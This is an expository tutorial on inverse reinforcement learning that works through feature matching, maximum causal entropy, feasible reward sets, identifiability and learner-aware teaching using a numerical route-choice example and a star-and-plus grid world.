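# Learning Reward Functions from Demonstrations When the Learner Need Not Copy the Teacher

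## Demonstrations, rewards and learners that do not copy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and a program searches for behaviour that maximises it. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to show than to write down. Driving is the standard example, since most adults drive competently but few could state how much following distance is worth one lane change. The teacher (many papers say "expert") is the agent that gives the demonstrations, and the learner is the agent that infers a reward from them and then acts.

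Suppose a driver shows a self-driving car how to get from one town to another on the least fuel, and the route runs along back roads. The car, however, is designed to prefer motorways, which are safer. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) starts from a conflict like this and adds two more examples: a robot teaching a vegetarian to roast a chicken, and a novice surgeon who does not dare to imitate a difficult procedure. Most work on IRL avoids such conflicts by assuming that the learner is able and willing to imitate the teacher. Unlike an imitator, a learner that chooses its own route needs a reward that is still right on roads the driver never took.

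### A route problem in numbers

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a starting distribution over states, transition probabilities (the dynamics, or what each action leads to in each state), a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the car makes only one decision on a trip. At a junction, it chooses the back road, the slow lane of the motorway or the fast lane. It spends two time steps on its chosen route, then arrives at its destination and stays there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so in this example it consists of three probabilities at the junction.

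With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for 0.9^t of its face value, and an agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for each step on the back road, 0.4 for each step in the slow lane (where the car saves fuel behind the lorries), and zero elsewhere. A driver who always takes the back road is on it at steps 1 and 2 and earns 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.855.

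The sum in that bracket, 1.71, is one entry of the driver's occupancy measure, which gives the discounted number of times a policy is expected to visit each state-action pair. The other entries are 1 for the junction and 7.29 for the destination. The entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Designers usually choose a few features, numbers φ(s) attached to each state, and use the feature expectations μ(π) instead of the whole measure. These are the discounted totals of each feature that a policy collects on average. In the route problem one feature marks the back road and the other marks the slow lane, so the driver's feature expectations are (1.71, 0). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s), then the return is R(π) = w · μ(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are.

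| Choice at the junction | Back-road feature | Slow-lane feature | Return with w = (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 1.71 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Motorway, slow lane | 0 | 1.71 | 0.684 |
| Motorway, fast lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds cost functions whose expected totals must stay within set thresholds. Suppose each step on the back road has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.342, a fifth of the expected total for a back-road trip (1.71). The car may then take the back road on one trip in five. Its best policy is to do so and take the slow lane otherwise, for a return of 0.2 × 0.855 + 0.8 × 0.684, or about 0.718. This limit is soft because it allows some use of the back road. If the threshold is zero, the limit is hard. Because no cost is negative, the car can never use the back road, and its best return is 0.684.

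### Two standard answers

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour in an MDP where everything but the reward is known. They first characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, which later work calls the feasible reward set. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives their condition from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. This condition requires that, in every state, the policy's action lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

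For the driver on the back road, any weights pass this test if the first is at least zero and at least as large as the second. The true weights (0.5, 0.4) pass, but so do (0.5, −0.4) and (0, 0). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing the last, degenerate case, in which a reward of zero everywhere "explains" any behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the ambiguity by trying to match the teacher's performance rather than recover the teacher's reward. Their learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations (feature matching). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those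 weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then has feature expectations within ε of the teacher's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* likens the weights to a classifier, in which each round's "reward" is whatever distinguishes the teacher from the candidates so far, and the next candidate is a policy that the classifier labels as the teacher.

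One author then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In one style, the aim was to hit as many other cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy, so the learned policy, if anything, hit cars slightly more often than the demonstrator did.

Matching leaves a loose end, because many policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose among them the policy with the highest causal entropy, the one whose actions are most random given what the agent knows at the moment of acting:

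$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The idea is to commit to nothing beyond the data, and Ziebart and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the worst-case error (measured as log-loss) in predicting the teacher's actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a reward comes out of it. They turn the matching requirement into a penalty with one multiplier θ per feature, and solving for the policy gives

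$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, but with a softened maximum, and the multipliers appear where reward weights would. Learning alternates between computing this policy for the current θ and updating θ by adding to each weight the demonstrations' total for its feature minus the learner's total.

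Using causal entropy matters for safety because the plain entropy of a whole trajectory also counts the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising plain entropy biases the learner towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy remains a standard choice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts it for models of very large interacting populations, again because demonstrations do not single out a reward.

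### Why copying works with the wrong reward

Feature matching comes with a guarantee that takes three lines to derive. Assume that the true reward is linear in the features, with weights w\* whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Write π\* for the teacher's optimal policy, μ̂ for the average feature totals in the demonstrations and π_L for the learner's policy. Suppose the demonstrations represent the teacher to within ε, and the learner matches the demonstrations to within ε, both in Euclidean distance. By the triangle inequality the learner is within 2ε of the teacher:

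$$\|\mu(\pi_L) - \mu(\pi^*)\|_2 \le \|\mu(\pi_L) - \hat\mu\|_2 + \|\hat\mu - \mu(\pi^*)\|_2 \le 2\epsilon$$

Since return is weights times feature expectations, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the distance into a loss of reward:

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_L) = w^* \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\pi_L)\big) \le \|w^*\|_2 \cdot 2\epsilon \le 2\epsilon$$

The last step holds because the Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the corresponding step for a different pair of norms, summing the absolute mismatches over the features and keeping each weight between −1 and 1. In the route problem, if ε = 0.05, the car falls at most 0.1 short of the driver's 0.855.

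This argument does not use the weights that the algorithm inferred. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. A car that copies the driver does just as well if it infers (0.5, −0.4) instead of (0.5, 0.4).

The guarantee has two practical limits even for a willing imitator. It covers only what the features record. If the true reward has a part that no combination of features captures, Abbeel and Ng bound the extra loss in proportion to the size of that part, which is little comfort when the missing part is a hazard that nobody measured. The number of demonstrations also enters. Their sufficient condition is

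$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

for k features and failure probability δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, a total loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it asks for about 175,000 trips. That is a worst-case figure, and in their grid-world experiments a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the teacher.

### The step that fails

The triangle inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz hold for any learner, but a learner with its own limits cannot satisfy the premise that it matches the demonstrations to within a small ε. This premise takes several forms in the literature. Ziebart and colleagues require that the feature constraints be achievable, which follows naturally when teacher and learner share the same dynamics. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat IRL as a game in which one player picks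 a policy and the other picks the reward on which that policy falls furthest behind the teacher. They assume that the teacher's policy is among those the learner can choose, and note that without this assumption they would get only weaker bounds, relative to the best policy in the learner's class.

If the car is forbidden to use the back road, its feature expectations can range from (0, 0), when it always drives in the fast lane, to (0, 1.71), when it always drives in the slow lane. The driver's are (1.71, 0), which is 1.71 away from the fast lane and 2.42 from the slow lane. A car that matches the driver as closely as it can will therefore drive in the fast lane and save no fuel. If the car may instead take the back road on one trip in five, the closest match spends the other four trips in the fast lane and earns a reward of 0.171. The best policy open to it earns 0.718, and the difference,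 0.547, is its regret. Tschiatschek and colleagues show the same problem in a grid world with objects worth 1.0 and 0.9. Their learner must keep away from something near the better object, and its closest match to the optimal demonstration is clearly worse than a policy that collects the other object.

Among motorway policies, driving in the fast lane minimises the worst possible shortfall against the driver over all weight vectors of length at most 1. A learner with no information about the slow lane therefore has some reason to avoid it. But the driver wanted to save fuel, and the car has made no use of that fact.

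Planning with the inferred reward does not help the car either. If the maximum causal entropy method starts with zero weights, its initial policy takes each road a third of the time and collects (0.57, 0.57), so the first update moves the weights in the direction (1.14, −0.57). The slow lane gets a negative weight because the driver never used it, and further updates lower that weight. A variant that tolerates a small mismatch in each feature leaves the weight at zero, which ties the two lanes. Neither version comes near the true value of 0.4, which a car confined to the motorway now depends on.

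Better features would have helped more than a better algorithm. Suppose the two road markers were replaced with one feature for fuel economy, set to 1 on the back road, 0.8 in the slow lane and 0 in the fast lane. The same demonstration would then yield a positive weight on economy, and the car would take the slow lane under both the closest match and the learned reward. However, the designer would have to decide what the back road and the slow lane have in common when choosing that feature.

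### Four reasons to depart from the teacher

The matching premise fails for learners that cannot reach the teacher's feature expectations and for those that could but should not.

The car that keeps to motorways is a learner with its own limits. Tschiatschek and colleagues count behavioural biases, mismatched worldviews and physical constraints among such limits. The teacher and learner share the same road network and true reward, but the learner accepts a smaller set of policies. The problem therefore includes how such a learner balances its own preferences against the teacher's reward.

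A change of dynamics, body or task also makes the match impossible, and this is where the case for learning a reward is strongest. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the noise of the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays valid and at most needs extending to new states. Swamy and colleagues list transfer across problems as one of three main benefits of IRL and cite uses in robotics and computer vision. Both arguments assume that the learner has the right reward. Feature matching does not ensure this, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the reward weights, although those in the driving experiment mostly looked sensible. The best-known guarantee in the field therefore does not support transfer, the advantage most often claimed for IRL.

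Teachers also make mistakes, and a learner that matches them perfectly repeats those mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that imitation methods do not in general aim to outperform the expert, though a growing number try to correct for poor demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy partly addresses this by modelling the teacher's lapses as random. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The controller that was optimal for the inferred cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost, and often better. This result depends on the quadratic form of the cost in that problem and on the errors being random. If a driver misses the same turning every day, the learner cannot tell that mistake from a preference for the longer route.

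Sometimes the learner has a different role from the teacher, so copying would not help even if the teacher were flawless and had an identical body. Someone carrying one end of a table wants help with the other end, and a robot that grabs the same end gets in the way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now known as an assistance game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The robot should act on that reward from its own position, which may require actions the human has never performed.

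### What to settle before choosing a method

Feature matching requires the learner to match the teacher's feature totals, but it can take different actions to do so. If the driver's back road is closed and another like it is open, the car can take the detour and keep the 2ε guarantee. The problem is harder when every permitted policy has different totals from the teacher's, because the learner must then rank outcomes that the teacher passed over or never faced. It helps to list the comparisons the learner will have to make and note whether the demonstrations provide any evidence about them.

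Applications also differ in what the designer knows about the teacher, including whether the driver is near-optimal, erratic or consistently wrong, and what choices the driver had. A van driver who is legally barred from the motorway will produce the same trips as one who loves back roads, and an algorithm that assumes the driver chose freely will mistake the legal restriction for a preference. In some applications the designer already knows the teacher's reward and needs to learn the limits the teacher was respecting.

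The designer also has to specify which limits the learner must never break, because a penalty in the reward may not be enough to enforce them. Suppose the car has the true weights and loses 0.15 for each step on the back road. The back road is then worth 0.35 a step and the slow lane 0.4, so the car stays on the motorway. If the slow lane closes for repairs, the only alternative to the back road is the fast lane, which is worth 0, so the car returns to the back road despite the penalty. A cost threshold of zero for the back road would have kept it in the fast lane.

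## What demonstrations can settle about a reward

A car that may not use the back road has to rank the slow lane against the fast lane, but the driver's trips include neither. Whether more trips by the same driver could ever reveal that ranking depends on how many different rewards fit the trips and what the learner may assume about how the driver chooses.

Both points are easier to see in a three-state version of the route problem. The states are the junction, the back road and the destination, where the reward is always 0. Turning onto the back road earns 0, and the single step along it to the destination earns 0.95. Both motorway lanes lead straight from the junction to the destination, with a reward of 0.684 for the slow lane and 0 for the fast lane. With γ = 0.9, the back road, slow lane and fast lane return 0.855, 0.684 and 0, as before. Rewards now depend on the state and action, r(s,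 a), or on the whole transition, R(s, a, s′).

### Rewards that fit the same trips

Any constant reward, including zero, fits every demonstration. Adding a constant c to a reward doesn't change the best policy, provided the destination receives it too, because every return then rises by c/(1 − γ), or 10c when γ = 0.9. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

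Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ of the state (the potential), set it to zero in terminal states, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take Φ = 1 at the junction, 2 on the back road and 0 at the destination:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to back road | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Back road to destination | 0.95 | 0.95 + 0 − 2 = −1.05 |
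| Junction to destination, slow lane | 0.684 | 0.684 + 0 − 1 = −0.316 |
| Junction to destination, fast lane | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The back road now returns 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.05) = −0.145. The returns of all three routes have fallen by exactly 1, the potential at the junction, because the potential added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that, in general, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the average potential of the starting state. The ranking of policies stays the same, but individual reward entries can no longer be read as preferences. Someone who inspected the shaped reward would conclude that this driver hates being on the back road.

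Finally, demonstrations do not determine the exact rewards of actions the teacher never takes. If the slow lane were worth −5, or the fast lane 0.8, the driver would still choose the back road, and the trips would look the same.

### The feasible reward set

Instead of picking one reward from this crowd, a learner can try to describe all of them. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, define the feasible reward set as every reward whose optimal action values make the teacher's choices greedy. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V\*(s) is the largest of these values in the state. A reward r is feasible when, in every state,

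$$Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)\ \text{ if } \pi_E(a\mid s) > 0, \qquad Q^*(s,a) \le V^*(s)\ \text{ if } \pi_E(a\mid s) = 0,$$

where π_E is the teacher's policy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if the second inequality is strict, the teacher's policy is the only optimal one. That excludes the constant reward, under which a planner could do anything.

These conditions only test a given reward. To generate the whole set, solve them for r, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do for tasks of fixed length. The discounted version is

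$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\}$$

Here V can be any function of the state, and each gap A(s, a) can be any nonnegative number. The terms in V are potential shaping of a zero reward, with Φ = −V, so a feasible reward is a shaped zero reward minus a penalty of any size on each action the teacher avoids. In the route problem, the true reward has V = 0.855 at the junction and 0.95 on the back road, with gaps of 0.171 for the slow lane and 0.855 for the fast lane. Swapping the two gaps gives another feasible reward, under which the fast lane is the better of the two lanes.

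Estimating the set takes data even in favourable conditions. When the learner can query the teacher and the environment in any state, Metelli and colleagues (2023) show that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

for S states, A actions, H steps, accuracy ε and failure probability δ. Sampling all states uniformly achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Small errors in the estimated dynamics then move the set only slightly.

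That stability disappears if the designer narrows the set by requiring rewards to depend on the state alone. In their counterexample, the teacher's action leads to one of two outcomes with probability slightly above one half in the true model and slightly below one half in the estimated model. Such a slight misestimate can reverse which outcome the teacher seems to prefer, so the two sets of state-only rewards stay at least 1 apart on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error.

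A learner that has only recorded trips is worse off because it cannot query the states the teacher avoids. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) constructs pairs of environments whose feasible reward sets are a fixed distance apart, so no single estimate can be close to both.

### What a noisy teacher reveals

The gaps stay unknown because a perfect driver never takes the inferior roads. A driver who sometimes does take them gives away more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the teacher maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choice at each step. This is the maximum causal entropy policy again, with the exponent Q − V divided by a noise level λ. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives their first theorem: for any policy with all probabilities positive and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces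 that policy with v as its value function,

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

This is the formula for the feasible set with the free gap replaced by the observed quantity −λ log π_E(a | s). Potential shaping is now the only freedom left in the reward, as a count of unknowns confirms. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one value of v per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined on sets the teacher never visits.

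If λ = 0.2, the driver takes the back road on 69.5% of trips, the slow lane on 29.6% and the fast lane on about 1%. The difference in value between the two lanes is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which gives the correct figure of 0.684. The car that has to stay on the motorway can therefore learn how the lanes compare from the trips on which the driver took the motorway instead of the better back road.

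Under this assumption, though, the learner needs more demonstrations from a better teacher, because a better teacher chooses the worse options less often. With λ = 0.02, the same driver uses the slow lane about once in 5,000 trips and the fast lane about once in four billion billion. If the teacher never takes an action, the logarithm of that action's probability is minus infinity, and no finite reward fits it. The model therefore rules out a teacher who never breaks a safety limit.

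Cao and colleagues also take λ as known. If the learner assumes 0.4 when the true value is 0.2, every difference in reward it infers will be twice as large as it should be. The model also treats more frequent choices as more valuable, so trips in the slow lane raise that lane's inferred reward even if the driver took them because he misread a sign. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrators rarely fit either the optimal or the noisy model exactly.

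Restricting the reward or adding a second environment can further reduce the remaining freedom in v. Cao and colleagues find that demonstrations from one noisy teacher in a deterministic environment can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, if a chain of shared predecessors links all the states. Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine general rewards up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a rank test on the transition matrices for whether the environments differ enough.

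### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Whether the ambiguity left by demonstrations matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat the data source as a function f of the reward (for instance, the policy that the reward induces) and the application as another function g. The data are good enough for the application if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g. For each source and application, they list the changes to the reward that do not affect the function's value.

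Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal teacher determine the reward up to changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. These are exactly the changes that a learner can tolerate if it only wants an optimal policy in the same environment. Demonstrations from a noisy teacher determine the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average reward the same. Neither affects how policies rank. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the whole ranking may be worth preserving even for an ordinary learner, since practical algorithms often stop short of the optimum. The ranking matters far more to a learner that cannot use the optimal policy.

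The table applies these results to three kinds of learner, all with the same dynamics and discount factor as the teacher.

| How the learned reward differs from the true one | Unrestricted learner | Learner that may not take some actions | Learner that subtracts penalties of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added everywhere | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Positive rescaling | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
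| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Different gaps for untaken actions | Harmless while every gap is positive | Can mislead | Can mislead |

Rescaling the learned reward can change the learner's choice when the learner has something else to weigh against that reward. The car that loses 0.15 for each step on the back road preferred the slow lane, by 0.4 to 0.35. If the learned weights are doubled and the penalty stays the same, the car prefers the back road, by 0.85 to 0.8.

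An imitator will therefore drive like the teacher if it plans with any reward in the feasible set that has positive gaps. Once the learner departs from the teacher, its behaviour depends on which of these rewards it uses. If the car must stay on the motorway, it takes the lane with the smaller gap, but a driver who never leaves the back road gives no evidence about which lane that is.

Potential shaping can lead a learner to choose the wrong action when the environment changes. Suppose a new bypass makes the turn for the back road lead straight to the destination. A learner that stored the shaped rewards by state and action has 0.8 for the turn and −0.316 for the slow lane, so it makes the turn. But the turn's true reward is 0, while the slow lane's is 0.684. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. They show that a reward that fits the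 data perfectly can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a method that cannot distinguish between rewards differing only by potential shaping cannot guarantee transfer, even between nearly equal discount factors. In the route problem, if the potential of the back road is raised from 2 to 20, the turn earns 17 and the road −19.05, which still gives −0.145 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.91 the back road's value falls to −0.336, below the slow lane's −0.316, so the learner switches to the slow lane. Under the true reward, the back road would still be better by a wide margin.

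### Rules for choosing one reward

A planner usually needs a single reward, so every practical method includes a rule for choosing one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares such rules for a learner that faces new dynamics or a cost budget. Some methods take any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimise the worst regret over all feasible rewards, or the average regret under some weighting of them.

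Maximum margin, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm applies in every round, belongs to the first group. It avoids the constant reward but lowers the rewards of all the alternatives together, so if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, both motorway lanes end up at −1. Lazzati and Metelli regard the rule as a heuristic that makes sense mainly for imitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds feasible sets from imperfect teachers and chooses the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrations and a deliberately poor baseline policy. If that baseline picks its road at random, it visits both lanes equally often and provides no reason to prefer either.

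The reward that maximum entropy selects depends on the features the designer gives it. With markers for the back road and the slow lane, it gave the slow lane a negative weight and so favoured the fast lane. If the designer adds a third marker, for the fast lane, the two lanes tie. The driver's trips are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of features. Cao and colleagues also point out that the version that weights whole trajectories by their total reward implicitly sets the value function to a constant, as if the teacher cared only about the immediate step. More recent work makes the selection criterion explicit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a least-squares representative, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that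 are sparse or of low rank.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every reward, and multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the demonstrations to obtain a posterior. It can then plan with the posterior mean, because a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest average return is the best policy for the average reward. The remaining difficulty is choosing the prior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the common choice, uniform over rewards between −1 and 1, can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. This happens even in the three-state problem. With the destination's reward fixed at zero, a uniform prior makes the back road optimal with probability of about 36% and each lane with 32%, only because the back road adds up two random rewards and so reaches extreme totals more often.

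The cautious alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The designer must then choose a bound on the rewards, because the feasible set is unbounded, and the optimisation is hard in general. The method can also lower the true return. With rewards between −1 and 1, a car that commits to one lane risks a regret of 2, while a car that chooses its lane by coin toss risks at most 1. A car that minimises worst-case regret would therefore toss the coin and get a true return of 0.342, instead of the 0.684 available in the slow lane.

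### Reward centroids

Lazzati and Metelli keep the averaging but correct the prior. They limit the size of the optimal values V and the gaps A that the reward produces, rather than the size of the reward itself. For a fixed deterministic policy, the formula for the feasible set is an invertible linear map from values and gaps to rewards. This map shrinks volume by a factor that depends on the policy, so they widen the permitted range of V by just enough to cancel the shrinkage. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for the same volume of rewards.

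The centroid is the average of all rewards in this region that fit the demonstrations, and it needs almost no calculation. The values V range symmetrically around zero, so they average out. Each gap ranges evenly from zero to some limit C, so it averages C/2. Actions the teacher takes thus get 0 and the others get −C/2. After adding C/2 and dividing by it, the result for a deterministic teacher is

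$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the teacher visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \\ 0 & \text{if the teacher visits } s \text{ and does not take } a \\ 1/|\mathcal{A}| & \text{if the teacher never visits } s \end{cases}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. If the teacher is noisy in the sense of Cao and colleagues and visits every state, the gaps are known, only V averages out, and the centroid is log π_E(a | s). A third model, in which the noise depends on ordinary optimal action values, gives the logarithm of each action's probability relative to the most likely action.

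In the deterministic case, the learner needs few demonstrations because it has to see each state only once. If the teacher visits 50 states and reaches even the rarest on one trip in ten, 70 trips give the exact centroid with 95% confidence. With noise, the sufficient number is about 36 million trips for a grid of 100 states and five actions, with the same one-in-ten visits, a rarest action of probability 0.05 and an error of 0.1.

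Lazzati and Metelli test the behaviour that this average, the centroid, produces. In a 10 × 10 grid, a teacher moves right for a few cells and stops. The learner then plans with the centroid in a second grid where every arrow action moves the agent the opposite way, and in some runs certain cells are off limits. They compare the resulting policy with the one whose occupancy measure in the new grid is closest to the teacher's in the old one. The two policies are much alike for all three models of the teacher. The main difference is that the centroid gives all visited states equal weight, while the closest match favours those the teacher visited most.

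So a method meant for generalisation ends up close to a rather literal form of imitation. The centroid rewards the action "right" in the cells where the teacher used it, even though that action now moves the agent left. The simulations compare behaviours on small grids and do not measure how much of a teacher's true reward the learner collects. Lazzati and Metelli also note that earlier work considered log π_E as a reward and found that it can fail in new environments. They argue that, without further information, it minimises average error under a prior that favours no policy over another.

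For a driver who always takes the back road, the rules leave the motorway car in the following position.

| Rule | What it selects | Preferred lane |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Lowest permitted reward for both lanes | Tie |
| Maximum entropy, two road markers | Negative weight on the slow lane | Fast |
| Maximum entropy, three road markers | Equal negative weights on both lanes | Tie |
| Bayesian mean, uniform prior | Equal averages for both lanes | Tie |
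| Reward centroid | 0 for both lanes | Tie |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Half the trips in each lane | None |

None of them finds the slow lane, and none could without further assumptions, because the trips would look the same if the two lanes swapped rewards. With the noisy driver at λ = 0.2, the centroid gives the slow lane log 0.296 (about −1.2) and the fast lane about −4.6, which is the right order.

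Comparisons between pieces of behaviour would settle the matter sooner, since Skalse and colleagues show that they can carry information that demonstrations lack. If people compare every pair of trajectory fragments many times, and err more often when the returns are close, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free answers reveal only how the fragments rank by return, which is not always enough when outcomes are uncertain. The ranking is enough for the car on the motorway, so the designer could ask the driver which lane is better.

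## Learners with their own preferences and limits

One remedy is to ask the driver which lane is better. Another is for him to change what he demonstrates. If he takes the slow lane, a car that has to stay on the motorway can copy him and earn 0.684, but his own return drops from 0.855 to the same figure. Tschiatschek and colleagues study when a teacher should depart from its optimal behaviour in this way, which depends on what the learner does with a demonstration it cannot or will not follow.

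### The learner's problem

Their learner works with two sets of features. Reward features φ_r record what the teacher may care about, and preference features φ_c record what the learner would rather avoid. Write μ_r(π) and μ_c(π) for the discounted totals of each that a policy collects, and μ̂_r for the reward-feature totals in the demonstrations. The learner then solves

$$\max_{\pi,\ \delta_r \ge 0,\ \delta_c \ge 0}\ H(\pi) - C_r\,\|\delta_r\| - C_c\,\|\delta_c\|$$

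subject to, for every reward feature i and every preference j,

$$|\mu_r(\pi)[i] - \hat\mu_r[i]| \le \bar\delta_r[i] + \delta_r[i], \qquad g_j(\mu_c(\pi)) \le \bar\delta_c[j] + \delta_c[j]$$

H is the causal entropy, and each g_j is a convex function, usually the total of one preference feature. The barred quantities are the deviations allowed without penalty. Any excess goes into δ_r or δ_c, which the objective penalizes with weight C_r for failing to match the teacher and C_c for going against the learner's own preferences. With no preferences and a very high C_r, the learner is the ordinary maximum causal entropy imitator.

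### When the learner can only project

Suppose all the allowances are zero, both prices are so high that entropy no longer matters, and C_c is far higher than C_r. The learner will then never buy an exception to its own limits, and its problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\ \|\mu_r(\pi) - \hat\mu_r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\mu_c(\pi)) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } j$$

Tschiatschek and colleagues call a learner's limits hard preference constraints. The learner's permitted set contains the reward-feature totals it can reach within these limits. If the teacher's totals lie in this set, the learner matches them. Otherwise, it projects them onto the set by choosing the closest permitted point.

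In an example grid world, each star is worth 1.0 and each plus 0.9, and an unrestricted agent can collect any mix of the two up to a discounted total of ten. The best policy collects only stars, so the teacher shows (10, 0), meaning ten stars and no pluses. The learner avoids something near the stars, and its permitted set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 6). It picks the permitted point closest to the demonstration, which is (1, 0), at a distance of 9 compared with 11.7 for (0, 6), and earns 1.0. If the teacher shows (0, 6) instead, the learner matches it and earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

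| Teacher shows (stars, pluses) | Teacher's return | Learner's closest permitted point | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10.0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (5, 5) | 9.5 | (0.30, 4.22) | 4.1 |
| (0, 10) | 9.0 | (0, 6) | 5.4 |
| (0, 6) | 5.4 | (0, 6) | 5.4 |

Each demonstration in this table is worse by the true reward than the one above it, yet the learner's return rises or stays the same. Some worse demonstrations would lower the learner's return, and showing (0, 0) would reduce it to zero. The third row also shows that the teacher can demonstrate something outside the learner's limits, as long as its projection is the point the learner should reach.

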